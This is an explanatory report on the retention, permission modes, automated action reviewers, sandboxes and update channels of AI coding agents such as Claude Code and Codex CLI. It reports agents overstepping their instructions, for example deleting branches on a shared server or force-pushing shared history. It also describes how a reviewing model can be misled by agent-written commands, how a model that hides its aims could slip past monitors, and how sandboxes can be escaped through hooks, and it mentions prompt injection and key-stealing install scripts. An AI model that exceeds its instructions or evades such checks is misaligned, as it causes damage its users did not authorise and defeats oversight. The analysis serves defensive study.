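Anthropic says it keeps the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and data-extortion campaigns can also be spread over many sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) adds that stolen customer credentials are hard to notice without a record of normal use. Anthropic denies that it wants the data for training.

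The argument is plausible for attacks that unfold over days or weeks, although in a campaign longer than 30 days, the early evidence could be deleted before anything flags the attack. It shows why someone should store the data for a while, but not why that has to be Anthropic. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software looks for patterns in the data and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read it. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications.

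In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find misuse across related requests while keeping zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The difference may be smaller than that headline suggests, because OpenAI's *Your data* reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. OpenAI would then keep their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person would read those logs unless the law required it. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images for manual review and reporting, according to its *Our commitment to zero data retention* (2026).

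### The copy on the user's disk

Claude Code's local transcripts also last 30 days by default. The user can change this period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting, but neither changing it nor deleting the local files affects Anthropic's copy. Zero data retention doesn't remove the local files.

Anthropic encrypts the data on its servers' disks. The transcript on the user's machine is plain text, so any program running with the user's permissions can normally read it. If Claude opened a file of passwords during the session, the passwords are probably in the transcript.

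A transcript can survive for more than 30 days. According to *Cleanup & Retention*, unofficial documentation by brewpirate, Claude Code deletes old transcripts when it starts, judging their age by the date each file last changed. Old transcripts would therefore stay on a laptop where nobody opens Claude Code, and resuming a session would restart its 30 days. Soldani adds that, by default, sessions started or last continued in the Claude desktop app are kept regardless of age. The cleanup also skips auto memory, so notes that Claude made during a session can outlast its transcript.

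### The compliance record

Enterprise customers can have Anthropic keep another copy for them. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that customers could retrieve transcripts of local Claude Code sessions from Anthropic's servers. Each record includes the prompts, responses, tool activity and the user's email address.

Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the customer sets a shorter period. Anthropic's *Visibility* gives the minimum as 30 days. Anthropic captures local sessions only while the customer has the Compliance API turned on, so turning it on after an incident can't recover earlier sessions. Anthropic doesn't capture sessions under zero data retention, and the beta excluded Claude Code used through the API or another company's cloud.

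A developer on an Enterprise plan who reads only Claude Code's data-usage documentation could therefore expect her text to be deleted after 30 days, even if her employer has arranged for Anthropic to keep it for six years.

### An incident discovered after 45 days

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code on 1 September 2026 to tidy her company's online storage. The agent writes and runs a script that deletes old invoices, including some the company is legally required to keep. Nobody notices until 16 October, 45 days later, when an auditor asks for one of them. Anthropic's systems didn't flag the session, the developer sent no feedback, and no legal order required Anthropic to keep the session data.

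| Account used on 1 September | Anthropic's copy on 16 October |
|---|---|
| Personal, model improvement on | May exist in de-identified form until September 2031 |
| Personal, model improvement off | Deleted |
| Team or API key | Deleted |
| Enterprise, Compliance API off | Deleted |
| Enterprise, Compliance API on | Exists until September 2032, unless the company chose a shorter period that has already ended |
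| Enterprise or API key with zero data retention | Never stored |

Anthropic may still have the text from the personal account with model improvement on, but after removing identifying details it may be unable to find this developer's session for an investigator. Using a Covered Model would not have helped, because its 30-day retention period also ended around 1 October.

The answer changes if the developer shared the session. A transcript shared through the survey could exist until about March 2027, and a `/feedback` report until September 2031. With zero data retention, she couldn't have sent either. If the session had been flagged, the provider could have kept it until September 2028 under any of these accounts. But deleting old invoices looks like ordinary work, so a misuse scanner would have had little reason to flag it.

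How long the local transcript is kept doesn't depend on the type of account. If the developer has opened Claude Code since early October, the program has probably deleted the file. It may still be there if she resumed the session later, set a longer retention period or hasn't opened Claude Code since then. A backup of her laptop may contain a copy.

The company would also find no stored prompts at OpenAI if its account had zero data retention. For the other OpenAI and Google accounts, it would need to check the terms that applied on 1 September.

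If every transcript is gone, the company can still look for the script on the developer's disk and check the storage service's logs. The logs may show which account deleted which invoices and when, but not whether the developer or the agent chose the cut-off date.

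## Who approves each action

Approving a tool call allows a command to start, while a sandbox limits what the command can reach. If a developer approves `npm test` for the online shop described earlier, she also lets the test script contact the payment company. A sandbox without network access would block that request even though she approved the command.

### Permission modes

The decision to approve an action can rest with the user, a rule written earlier, a second model that reviews the action, or nobody. The table sorts the settings of Claude Code and Codex CLI into these four categories, based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as of November 2026 and OpenAI's documentation as of May. It omits Gemini CLI because details about its current modes are unconfirmed.

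| Who decides | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Manual, called `default` in settings files: asks before most edits, shell commands and network access | `on-request`: asks when a command needs to leave the sandbox |
| A standing rule | `acceptEdits`: edits and common file commands in the project run, and most other commands still prompt. `dontAsk`: the harness refuses anything that would otherwise prompt | `untrusted`: commands in a trusted set run, and others prompt |
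| A reviewing model | `auto` | `on-request` with `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"` |
| Nobody | `bypassPermissions`, with a few exceptions | `never` together with `danger-full-access` |

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which Claude explores the project and writes a plan. The harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.

Claude Code's Manual mode decides whether to ask for approval based on the kind of action. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks only when a command needs more access than the sandbox allows. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically covers the current workspace and has no network access. With approvals set to `never`, Codex doesn't ask at all, but the sandbox still applies unless the user removes it too.

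Codex asks the user to review actions by default. Claude Code used to do the same, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise and API users still started in Manual mode. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider, unless the user or organisation has chosen another mode.

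Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules and those using a model that auto mode doesn't support. Headless runs also start in Manual mode, but nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the harness refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the program running Claude Code approves it.

Users can add their own rules to any mode. Soldani explains that Claude Code checks rules that deny an action first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow it. A narrow permission therefore can't override a broad prohibition. Deny rules apply even in `bypassPermissions`.

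Claude Code also checks for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as `rm -rf ~`, which erases the user's home folder. In auto mode, it shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that these checks can miss some commands.

### How automated review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a git repository. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In auto mode, the deletion would go through these steps:

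1. The harness compares the command with the user's rules. If a rule matches, it usually settles the matter. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the review.
2. If no rule matches, the harness approves reads and most edits inside the project by itself. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so it needs a review.
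3. The reviewer, a second model that Anthropic calls a classifier, receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file, earlier tool calls other than simple reads and searches, and the proposed command.
4. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage.
5. If the quick check flags the command, the reviewer examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Here it should block the deletion, because the request was vague and the loss could be permanent.
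6. The harness doesn't run a blocked command. It returns the refusal to Claude as a tool result, usually with the name of the rule, and Claude can look for a safer way or ask the user.

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. In a headless run with no one to ask, it refuses the action and Claude continues working.

Anthropic's harness removes Claude's explanations from what it sends to the reviewer, so that they can't sway the reviewer toward approval. It also removes tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page (prompt injection). A separate check on the server scans tool results for such instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads the results.

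Without this material, the reviewer can't always tell where Claude got a detail. If Claude wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and reports that a version of the reviewer that saw the material did worse on the company's test of overeager actions.

The agent can still influence the reviewer through the commands it writes. Li and colleagues found this weakness in their experiments, because a model-based permission monitor receives text that the agent controls. They also found that individual tools do their own permission checks, so an agent may be able to make a change through the shell after the file tool has refused it. Subagents also inherit the permissions of the agent that started them. Anthropic partly addresses this last problem by reviewing a subagent's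 task before it starts, its actions while it works, and its report at the end.

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent keeps the same sandbox and limits, and only the reviewer of its requests changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate Codex agent considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex can try something else. After repeated refusals, the harness stops the run.

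OpenAI publishes the reviewer's code with the rest of Codex and lets users and companies replace parts of the reviewer's policy. A user who writes a lenient policy will get a lenient reviewer, unless their employer has imposed a stricter policy.

### A decision point on the provider's servers

In Manual mode, the decision to run a tool call is made on the user's machine. The provider can stop its model from producing the call, but cannot control whether the call runs once it has left the server.

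Automated review adds a second decision between the model proposing a command and the machine running it. Claude Code's reviewer is normally Claude Sonnet 5, which runs on a server, not on the user's machine. The harness can send the reviewer a separate request and wait for the answer. In newer versions, the harness can instead have the server check actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. Either way, the server's answer determines whether the harness runs the command.

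If the server accepts a session for review but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action, so a timeout on Anthropic's side can stop a command on a user's laptop. If the server doesn't offer the review, or a company's gateway removes the request for it, Claude Code goes back to sending its own requests to the reviewer.

Anthropic specifies the reviewer's input only for the separate requests that the harness sends. When the server does the review itself, it already has the tool results from the session's model requests, so it could consider those too.

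The company making the decision isn't always Anthropic. If a customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request for review goes there too.

The provider also depends on the harness to enforce the reviewer's verdict, and the user can leave auto mode with a keystroke. Reads and most edits inside the project never reach the reviewer. A hook can also change a command after the server has approved it. Claude Code can refuse a command because it was changed, which prevents some mismatches between the command the model requested and the one that runs.

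### How often people refuse

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which gave a figure of 93% in an earlier engineering article. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Even Codex's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it gets.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and it sees this as evidence that they examine plans more closely. But a developer may reject a plan because she wants a different design, even if she sees no danger in it.

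To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six that auto mode would have allowed.

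The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study is good evidence that people overlook dangerous prompts, but it probably overstates how often they do so at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so none of their own code or customers were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default and sells the long unattended runs that auto mode allows.

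Many users have already stopped reviewing each command, so for them automated review replaces very little human review. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. Almost half of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, often one broad enough to permit nearly anything. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command starting with `python`.

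### How often automated reviewers are wrong

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 prompts showing a clearly dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
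| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 99.3% |

Only the first two rows can be compared directly. The other rows come from each company's own tests, which use different actions and different definitions of dangerous. When OpenAI adds destructive deletions and data tampering to its prompt-injection test, the score falls from 99.3% to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block.

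The 52 real actions are the most informative test of auto mode, because Claude had attempted them in actual work at Anthropic. The reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier set of proposed changes, but hasn't authorised Claude to overwrite the shared history.

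The quick first check missed only 6.6% of these dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The second check cut these false alarms to 0.4% but let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for fewer interruptions, and says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of important systems.

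Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions, Claude had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A prompt injection test provides more evidence about Codex's reviewer than about Claude Code's. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even in `bypassPermissions`, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. In Codex, Auto-review lowered the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI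 has since released a new version of its reviewer.

Codex needs few reviews because most of its work stays inside the sandbox. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside it. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

The reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on the reviewer to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could do its harm inside the sandbox or make a request that looks harmless. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

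Each review also uses tokens. When Claude Code sends a separate request for the review, those tokens cover part of the conversation and the proposed action. Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for review tokens in August. Enterprise and API customers still pay for them, except where the server does the review as part of the ordinary model requests.

### What a click proves

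A click on "Yes" shows that someone let a particular command run, but not that they read it or understood what it would do. A developer can't learn about the database, the four worker processes or the pretend order just by reading `npm test`. To give informed consent, the developer would have to know what the test script does, and perhaps whether the payment address belongs to the test service or the live one.

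Auto mode sets a stricter standard for consent than the permission prompts do. If the reviewer has blocked a force push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, the user can't lift the block by typing "you can force-push", because the message has to name the branch. In Manual mode, the user could approve the same command with one keypress.

Some approvals cover much more than one command. When someone first starts an interactive session with `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code asks them to accept responsibility for whatever happens without permission checks. It saves the answer and normally skips the question in later sessions, so that acceptance could be the only recorded consent to a deletion months later.

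In auto mode, the user might not approve any actions. A new user who keeps the default sees a notice once, with a link to the documentation, and the reviewer then decides which actions to approve. If something goes wrong, the lack of a click doesn't mean that the user ignored a warning, and the user may not know that another mode exists.

### What the provider learns about the mode

Codex includes the user's permission settings in its requests to the model. In Claude Code, a review request shows that the reviewer is active, which usually means the user is in auto mode. Without such requests, the mode is harder to infer, because neither Manual mode nor `bypassPermissions` needs them.

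Anthropic has other sources of information, since it can report how many sessions start in each mode and what kinds of rules users write. It doesn't explain in its August announcement how it collected these figures. Customers can export permission decisions and mode changes through OpenTelemetry, according to Soldani, but those records go to the customer's own collector.

Even a provider that knows the mode may not know who approved a particular action, because in Manual mode a rule or a hook may have approved it instead of the user. The harness has this information and could report it.

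During a Remote Control session, Claude Code normally sends the current mode to Anthropic's website. As of September, Anthropic made an exception for `bypassPermissions`. If someone switched to that mode at the terminal, the website kept showing the previous one.

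## Sandboxes and who configures them

Unlike an approval, a sandbox keeps limiting a command while it runs. The operating system starts the command with reduced rights and, as OpenAI explains in its account of building a sandbox for Windows, every program the command starts has the same limits. If a test script tries to write to the user's photo folder, the operating system blocks the write, whether it came from the model, an attacker or a developer's mistyped path.

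The command can still do damage inside those limits, such as deleting the project it is working on. Li and colleagues point out that a sandbox restricts the agent only at the sandbox's boundary, and that inside it an instruction planted in a web page can carry the same authority as one from the user. Claude Code's sandbox has an auto-allow mode, which runs most sandboxed commands without asking the user. According to Anthropic, when auto-allow is on, a shell command can change a source file without a prompt even in Manual mode, where the file-editing tool would need the user's approval.

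### Mechanisms on macOS, Linux and Windows

macOS includes a framework called Seatbelt, which applies a profile of allowed and forbidden operations to a program. All three harnesses use it.

On Linux, coding agents can use bubblewrap, a tool that gives each command a restricted view of the machine. Barbaste and colleagues describe how Codex uses it to make the whole disk read-only, then restores write access to the folders the command may change. Codex also runs the command in a separate network space with no outside connection.

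Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy that runs on the user's machine, outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the name of each requested host with a list. By default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can check where data is going but not what the data contains.

Windows had no ready-made equivalent, so OpenAI built two sandboxes. The first marks certain folders with an invented security identifier and runs commands with a token that allows writing only there (InfoQ, 2026). The second runs commands under separate local Windows accounts and controls their network access with firewall rules. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so users who want one have to run it in WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows, or in a container or virtual machine.

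Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, five have no built-in isolation, and a sixth, Hermes, leaves it to whatever container or remote machine the user chooses. Building a sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, but Hermes is one of the largest programs in the study, so its developers didn't leave one out simply to keep it small. The developers of Pi, a deliberately small harness, argue that users could easily mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary.

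### Defaults in the three products

The table uses Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from May. The Gemini CLI column describes the default Seatbelt profile on macOS, as documented in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Off | On in the default permission mode | The user can turn it on with a flag or setting |
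| Files a command can change | The project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders, except `.git` and Codex's own settings | The project |
| Files a command can read | Almost the whole computer | On Linux, the whole disk unless the user blocks paths | Most files |
| Network | Closed until someone approves a host | Closed until someone approves access | Open |
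| Who can change this | The user, an employer and, in part, the project's own files | The user or an employer | The user, by choosing another profile |

Claude Code's sandbox default matters more now that most interactive sessions start in auto mode. The reviewing model can't control a command once it starts, and without a sandbox the operating system lets the command do anything the user could do.

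Blocking writes doesn't stop a command from reading secrets. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of password and key files, so a sandboxed command can read the user's SSH keys unless the user blocks access to them. Anthropic's announcement of the sandbox argued that it needs both file and network limits, because an agent with an open network could send those keys elsewhere, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. By that reasoning, Gemini CLI's default profile protects most files from changes but not from theft. Gemini CLI removes environment variables that look like credentials before it runs a command, according to Barbaste and colleagues, but that doesn't protect keys stored in files.

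A user can also believe that a sandbox is on when it isn't. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because bubblewrap is missing, it runs commands without one unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. Codex shows a warning at startup when bubblewrap is missing. Newer versions of Codex combine file and network rules in named profiles, and a user can wrongly assume that their default profile is in effect. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that if the older setting `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file Codex loads, Codex normally uses the older settings instead of that profile.

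Someone other than the user may configure the sandbox. A project's settings files can make Claude Code run certain commands outside the sandbox, unless managed settings or a startup flag prevent this. A developer who downloads a stranger's repository may therefore also get sandbox exceptions that the stranger wrote. Project files can't turn off file isolation altogether, but until version 2.1.285 they could override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox.

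### What runs outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Several other parts of a session run outside it:

- The built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead.
- Hooks, local MCP servers and other helper programs have the user's full access.
- Commands on the `excludedCommands` list have no file or network limits, but they still go through the usual approval process.
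- Claude can retry a command that failed in the sandbox without it, if the permission mode or a rule allows the retry.
- Commands that the user types after `!` usually run unsandboxed.

Because of these gaps, a restriction can look complete when it isn't. A `denyRead` entry for `~/.ssh` stops shell commands from reading a key, but Claude's Read tool can still open the file, and the key then reaches the model provider in the next request. A permission rule that denies `Read` for the folder is safer because Claude Code applies it to both the Read tool and the sandbox.

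An approval can also cover more than the user intended. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it retries a command outside the sandbox. But if the user has written a rule allowing `curl *`, which can download from or send data to any address, Claude Code retries `curl` commands outside the sandbox without asking.

Exclusions can be just as broad. If a user excludes `docker compose *`, Claude can edit the file that defines what Docker runs and then start Docker with the user's full access.

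Hooks run outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed command that could write a new hook could later use it to escape. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings and hook files, even inside the project. Codex protects its settings folder and the whole `.git` folder, so an ordinary `git commit` would need permission to leave the sandbox.

According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex's sandbox, by contrast, covers the built-in file operations as well as shell commands, although users can write rules that let particular commands run outside it. OpenAI says that by default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can get web results while its commands have no network access.

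A user can also sandbox Claude Code's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers by running the entire program in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, as Anthropic recommends.

### One package installation, three network settings

Suppose the agent runs `npm install` to add a chart library to the online shop. npm downloads the library and everything it depends on, and some packages include scripts that run during installation. Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, describes the sandbox as the place to limit everything such a command sets off.

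In this example, an attacker has taken over one of the packages. That package's script looks for cloud keys in the user's home folder and tries to send them to `collector.example`. The sandbox is on with Claude Code's default file limits, so the script can read the keys but write only to the project and a temporary folder.

| Network access | What happens | What could be affected | What the provider receives |
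|---|---|---|---|
| None | npm can't download the packages, so the installation fails | Perhaps a few leftover files in the project | An error message |
| Only `registry.npmjs.org` | The installation works, but the script can't reach the attacker's server | The project's files, which the script can change | npm's output and, from Claude Code, the name of the blocked host |
| Unrestricted | The installation works, and the script sends the keys | Anything the keys open, perhaps the shop's customer database | npm's output, which may look normal |

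With no network access, the result depends on whether npm has already cached the packages on the machine. If it has, the installation may succeed and the script may run. The script can't send the keys, but it could add code to the shop that sends them later, when the developer starts the shop herself outside the sandbox.

Limiting access to named hosts gives the provider the best clue, because Claude Code adds the name of a blocked host to the command's result. An unfamiliar host in the middle of an installation is suspicious, and both the model and any monitoring on the provider's server could detect it. In Manual mode, though, Claude Code first prompts the user to approve or deny the host, and a developer who wants the installation to finish might click "Yes".

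Data can also leak from a sandbox that allows connections only to listed hosts. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out, and that a program may be able to disguise its real destination because the proxy accepts the hostname it is given without checking it. npm's registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, so the script might publish the keys there as a package under the attacker's account.

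Without restrictions, the provider may receive the same output as it would from a harmless installation. If the agent never opens the script or the key file, the model traffic would not reveal the theft.

Users can accidentally give an agent unrestricted network access. In Codex, `network_access = true` opens the whole network, and limiting it to named hosts also requires the `network_proxy` feature. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, the sandbox allows any host that the user hasn't explicitly denied, unless a stricter setting is on.

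Claude Code users can protect the keys by blocking access to the file that holds them or, on Linux, by masking it. With masking, the script reads a placeholder instead of the key. The proxy inserts the real key only in requests to hosts the user has approved for that key, so the shop's own tools can still log in.

### Containment and observation

A sandbox reduces what can happen without the provider's knowledge, but the operating system enforces its limits on the user's machine and doesn't need to contact anyone. The provider learns of a blocked action only if the harness includes it in a model request or in telemetry. It doesn't get a list of the actions the sandbox allowed.

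Knowing the sandbox's limits still helps the provider interpret what it receives. If Codex's requests showed that network access was off when the shop's tests ran, OpenAI could infer that the pretend order never reached the payment company, which it couldn't tell from "42 tests passed" alone. That inference would not hold if the command ran outside the sandbox or someone had altered the harness.

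By contrast, the eBPF monitor described earlier could have recorded the script opening the key file and connecting to the attacker's server, but it would not have prevented the theft. For a user who worries about both damage and privacy, a sandbox has the advantage of limiting the damage without sending the provider more data.

### Why providers leave it configurable

Ordinary development work often needs things that a sandbox blocks. Anthropic's documentation lists many failures:

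- Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox.
- Most database drivers can't connect, even to an approved host, because they ignore the proxy.
- On macOS, git can't reach a server over SSH.
- On Linux, a sandboxed test can't directly reach a database already running on the same machine.

A company's private network can cause similar trouble, because the harness's developer can't know which internal servers a build needs. If OpenAI or Anthropic imposed one fixed boundary on all users, many would probably turn the sandbox off or switch to another harness.

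Ubuntu 24.04 restricts a Linux feature that bubblewrap depends on, so the sandbox may need an exception to run. Anthropic tells users to add an exemption that applies only to bubblewrap. OpenAI's instructions include a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine, so a user may weaken the machine's own protection to get the sandbox working.

Running an agent in a container can create the same problem, because the container may block the features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to rely on the container and give Codex full access inside it, but warns that a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

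Stricter settings are workable when someone maintains them. OpenAI does not let its own staff use full-access mode. It allows the network destinations it expects and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This depends on people who know which destinations the work requires, and a developer working alone has to maintain the settings herself.

A provider can give less assurance about a sandbox when it is configurable. OpenAI can describe what Codex's default sandbox blocks, but it can't promise that those actions were blocked on a particular laptop. To establish that after an incident, an investigator would need the settings in force at the time, any exclusions and approved retries, and evidence that the sandbox had started. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* recommended in June that organisations add their approved tools to `excludedCommands`, so even a carefully managed company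 may have commands that run without a sandbox.

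## Updates and remote settings as means of control

Users and employers configure the sandbox, but the provider can change the agent after installation. It can publish a new binary to update the program on the user's machine. It can change a feature flag to make code already on the machine behave differently. It can change instructions, settings or lists of models that the harness downloads from a server. It can also serve a new model under a name the harness already uses.

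| Change | When it takes effect | What the user can notice | How the user can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New binary | Usually at the next start after a download | A new version number and any release notes | Turn off updates and stay on one version |
| Feature flag | When the harness next fetches its flags, sometimes in mid-session | Often only the changed behaviour | In Claude Code, turn off flags or telemetry |
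| Downloaded instructions, settings or model lists | At the next download, which is hourly for Claude Code's managed settings | Varies, and some changes bring no notice | Codex accepts a local model list, but employees can't override managed settings |
| New model behind an old name | At the next request | Perhaps a new model name, otherwise only different answers | Ask for the older model by its full name while the provider still offers it |

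Shipping a new binary is the slowest of these methods, but it can still be fast. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Code 2.1.111 and 2.1.112 on the same day, 16 April. The notes for 2.1.112 list only a fix for an error that made Opus 4.7 unavailable in auto mode. Users can tell from a version number that something has changed, but not what. The hidden date marker also reached users in an ordinary numbered release.

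A provider can change the model even for users who chose a particular one. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 the default Fable model, and Claude Code changed the saved setting of users who had chosen Fable 5.1 to the general name `fable`. The change was immediate on Pro and Max plans, while Team and Enterprise users kept their setting until their organisation allowed the change. Users who wanted 5.1 back had to select `claude-fable-5-1` again.

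Codex downloads some of its information about models. OpenAI lists metrics for how long Codex takes to fetch "remote model definitions" and to load them from a cache. A user can supply a local catalogue instead with the setting `model_catalog_json`. The metric names don't show how much of Codex's behaviour depends on these definitions, but readers can check that in its public code. OpenAI's server also adds a system message to each prompt that readers can't check. OpenAI could rewrite that message without sending anything to the user's machine, so staying on one version of Codex would not preserve the old text.

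### How Claude Code updates

How Claude Code updates depends on how the user installed it. According to Anthropic, the version from the native installer checks for updates at startup and periodically while it runs. It installs them in the background, and the new version takes effect at the next start. A developer who leaves a session open for three days may therefore still be running the old version after an update with a fix has been installed on her machine.

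Claude Code installed through npm also updates itself if it can write to its own folder. Homebrew, WinGet and the Linux package managers leave upgrades to the user by default. With Homebrew and WinGet, the user can have Claude Code run the upgrade, but the Linux package managers need administrator rights to upgrade it.

These rules have changed. In October 2025, Anthropic documented that Homebrew installations updated themselves unless the user turned this off. Someone who chose Homebrew then and still expects automatic updates could now be running an outdated version.

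Claude Code has two release channels. `latest`, the default, delivers every release as soon as it is out. `stable` is typically about a week behind and skips releases that introduce serious faults. A newly launched model can require a newer version than `stable` offers, so users who want the model immediately have to install that version before it reaches `stable`.

A user can stay on one version by specifying its number at installation and turning off updates. `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` stops only the background check, so the user can still update manually. `DISABLE_UPDATES` also blocks manual updates, which suits a company that tests each version before distributing it.

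The `minimumVersion` setting stops Claude Code from installing any version older than the one chosen, but it doesn't stop an old copy from running. An organisation can prevent versions that are too old from starting by setting `requiredMinimumVersion` in its managed settings. It can also set a maximum version to prevent people from running versions it hasn't tested.

Anthropic can set its own minimum version of Claude Code. The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) reports that the updater runs a function named `assertMinVersion()` at every launch. The function uses version information from the service that supplies feature flags. Drawing on a reading of the source code by the pseudonymous security researcher Antlers, The Register concludes that Anthropic can remove or disable particular versions.

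Users can confirm that an update came from Anthropic. Since version 2.1.89, Anthropic has signed a list of checksums, short codes computed from each program file. If the file on a user's machine produces a different code, it isn't the one Anthropic released. The signature protects against tampered copies, but not against mistakes or unwelcome features that Anthropic itself added.

### How Codex CLI and Gemini CLI update

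Codex leaves more of the updating to the user. OpenAI's installation page has a step named "Stay up to date" that directs users to the changelog for new versions. *codex update* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a built-in command that detects whether the user installed Codex through npm, Homebrew or a standalone download, then runs the matching upgrade. With `--check`, it only compares the installed version with the newest one. Previously, teams whose members had installed Codex in different ways needed different upgrade commands.

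The installation method also affects how out of date a copy is. In *Install and Update Codex CLI*, Crosley found the WinGet package three releases behind npm in October 2026, down from fourteen on 6 September. He also describes a background server, with its own updater, that Codex now starts by default for eligible interactive sessions. On some older installations, this updater can also replace the main program, so a user who never runs an upgrade command could still get a new version.

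It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's server or Gemini CLI's enforces a minimum version. Gemini CLI's current update defaults are also unconfirmed. Google's largest change to Gemini CLI was ending service for most individual users, which required no update and affected old and new versions alike.

### The switches in Claude Code's source

The Register describes several ways Anthropic could change Claude Code after installation. For example, Anthropic can switch feature flags during a session, including to turn analytics on or off.

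Server-managed settings give organisations a second channel of control. Claude Code fetches these settings from Anthropic's server every hour and applies changes without a restart. They can set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they run. `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` determines where model requests go, `PATH` determines which program starts when a command names `git`, and `LD_PRELOAD` can make Linux load extra code into a program. Whoever controls these three variables could redirect prompts or run code of their choice.

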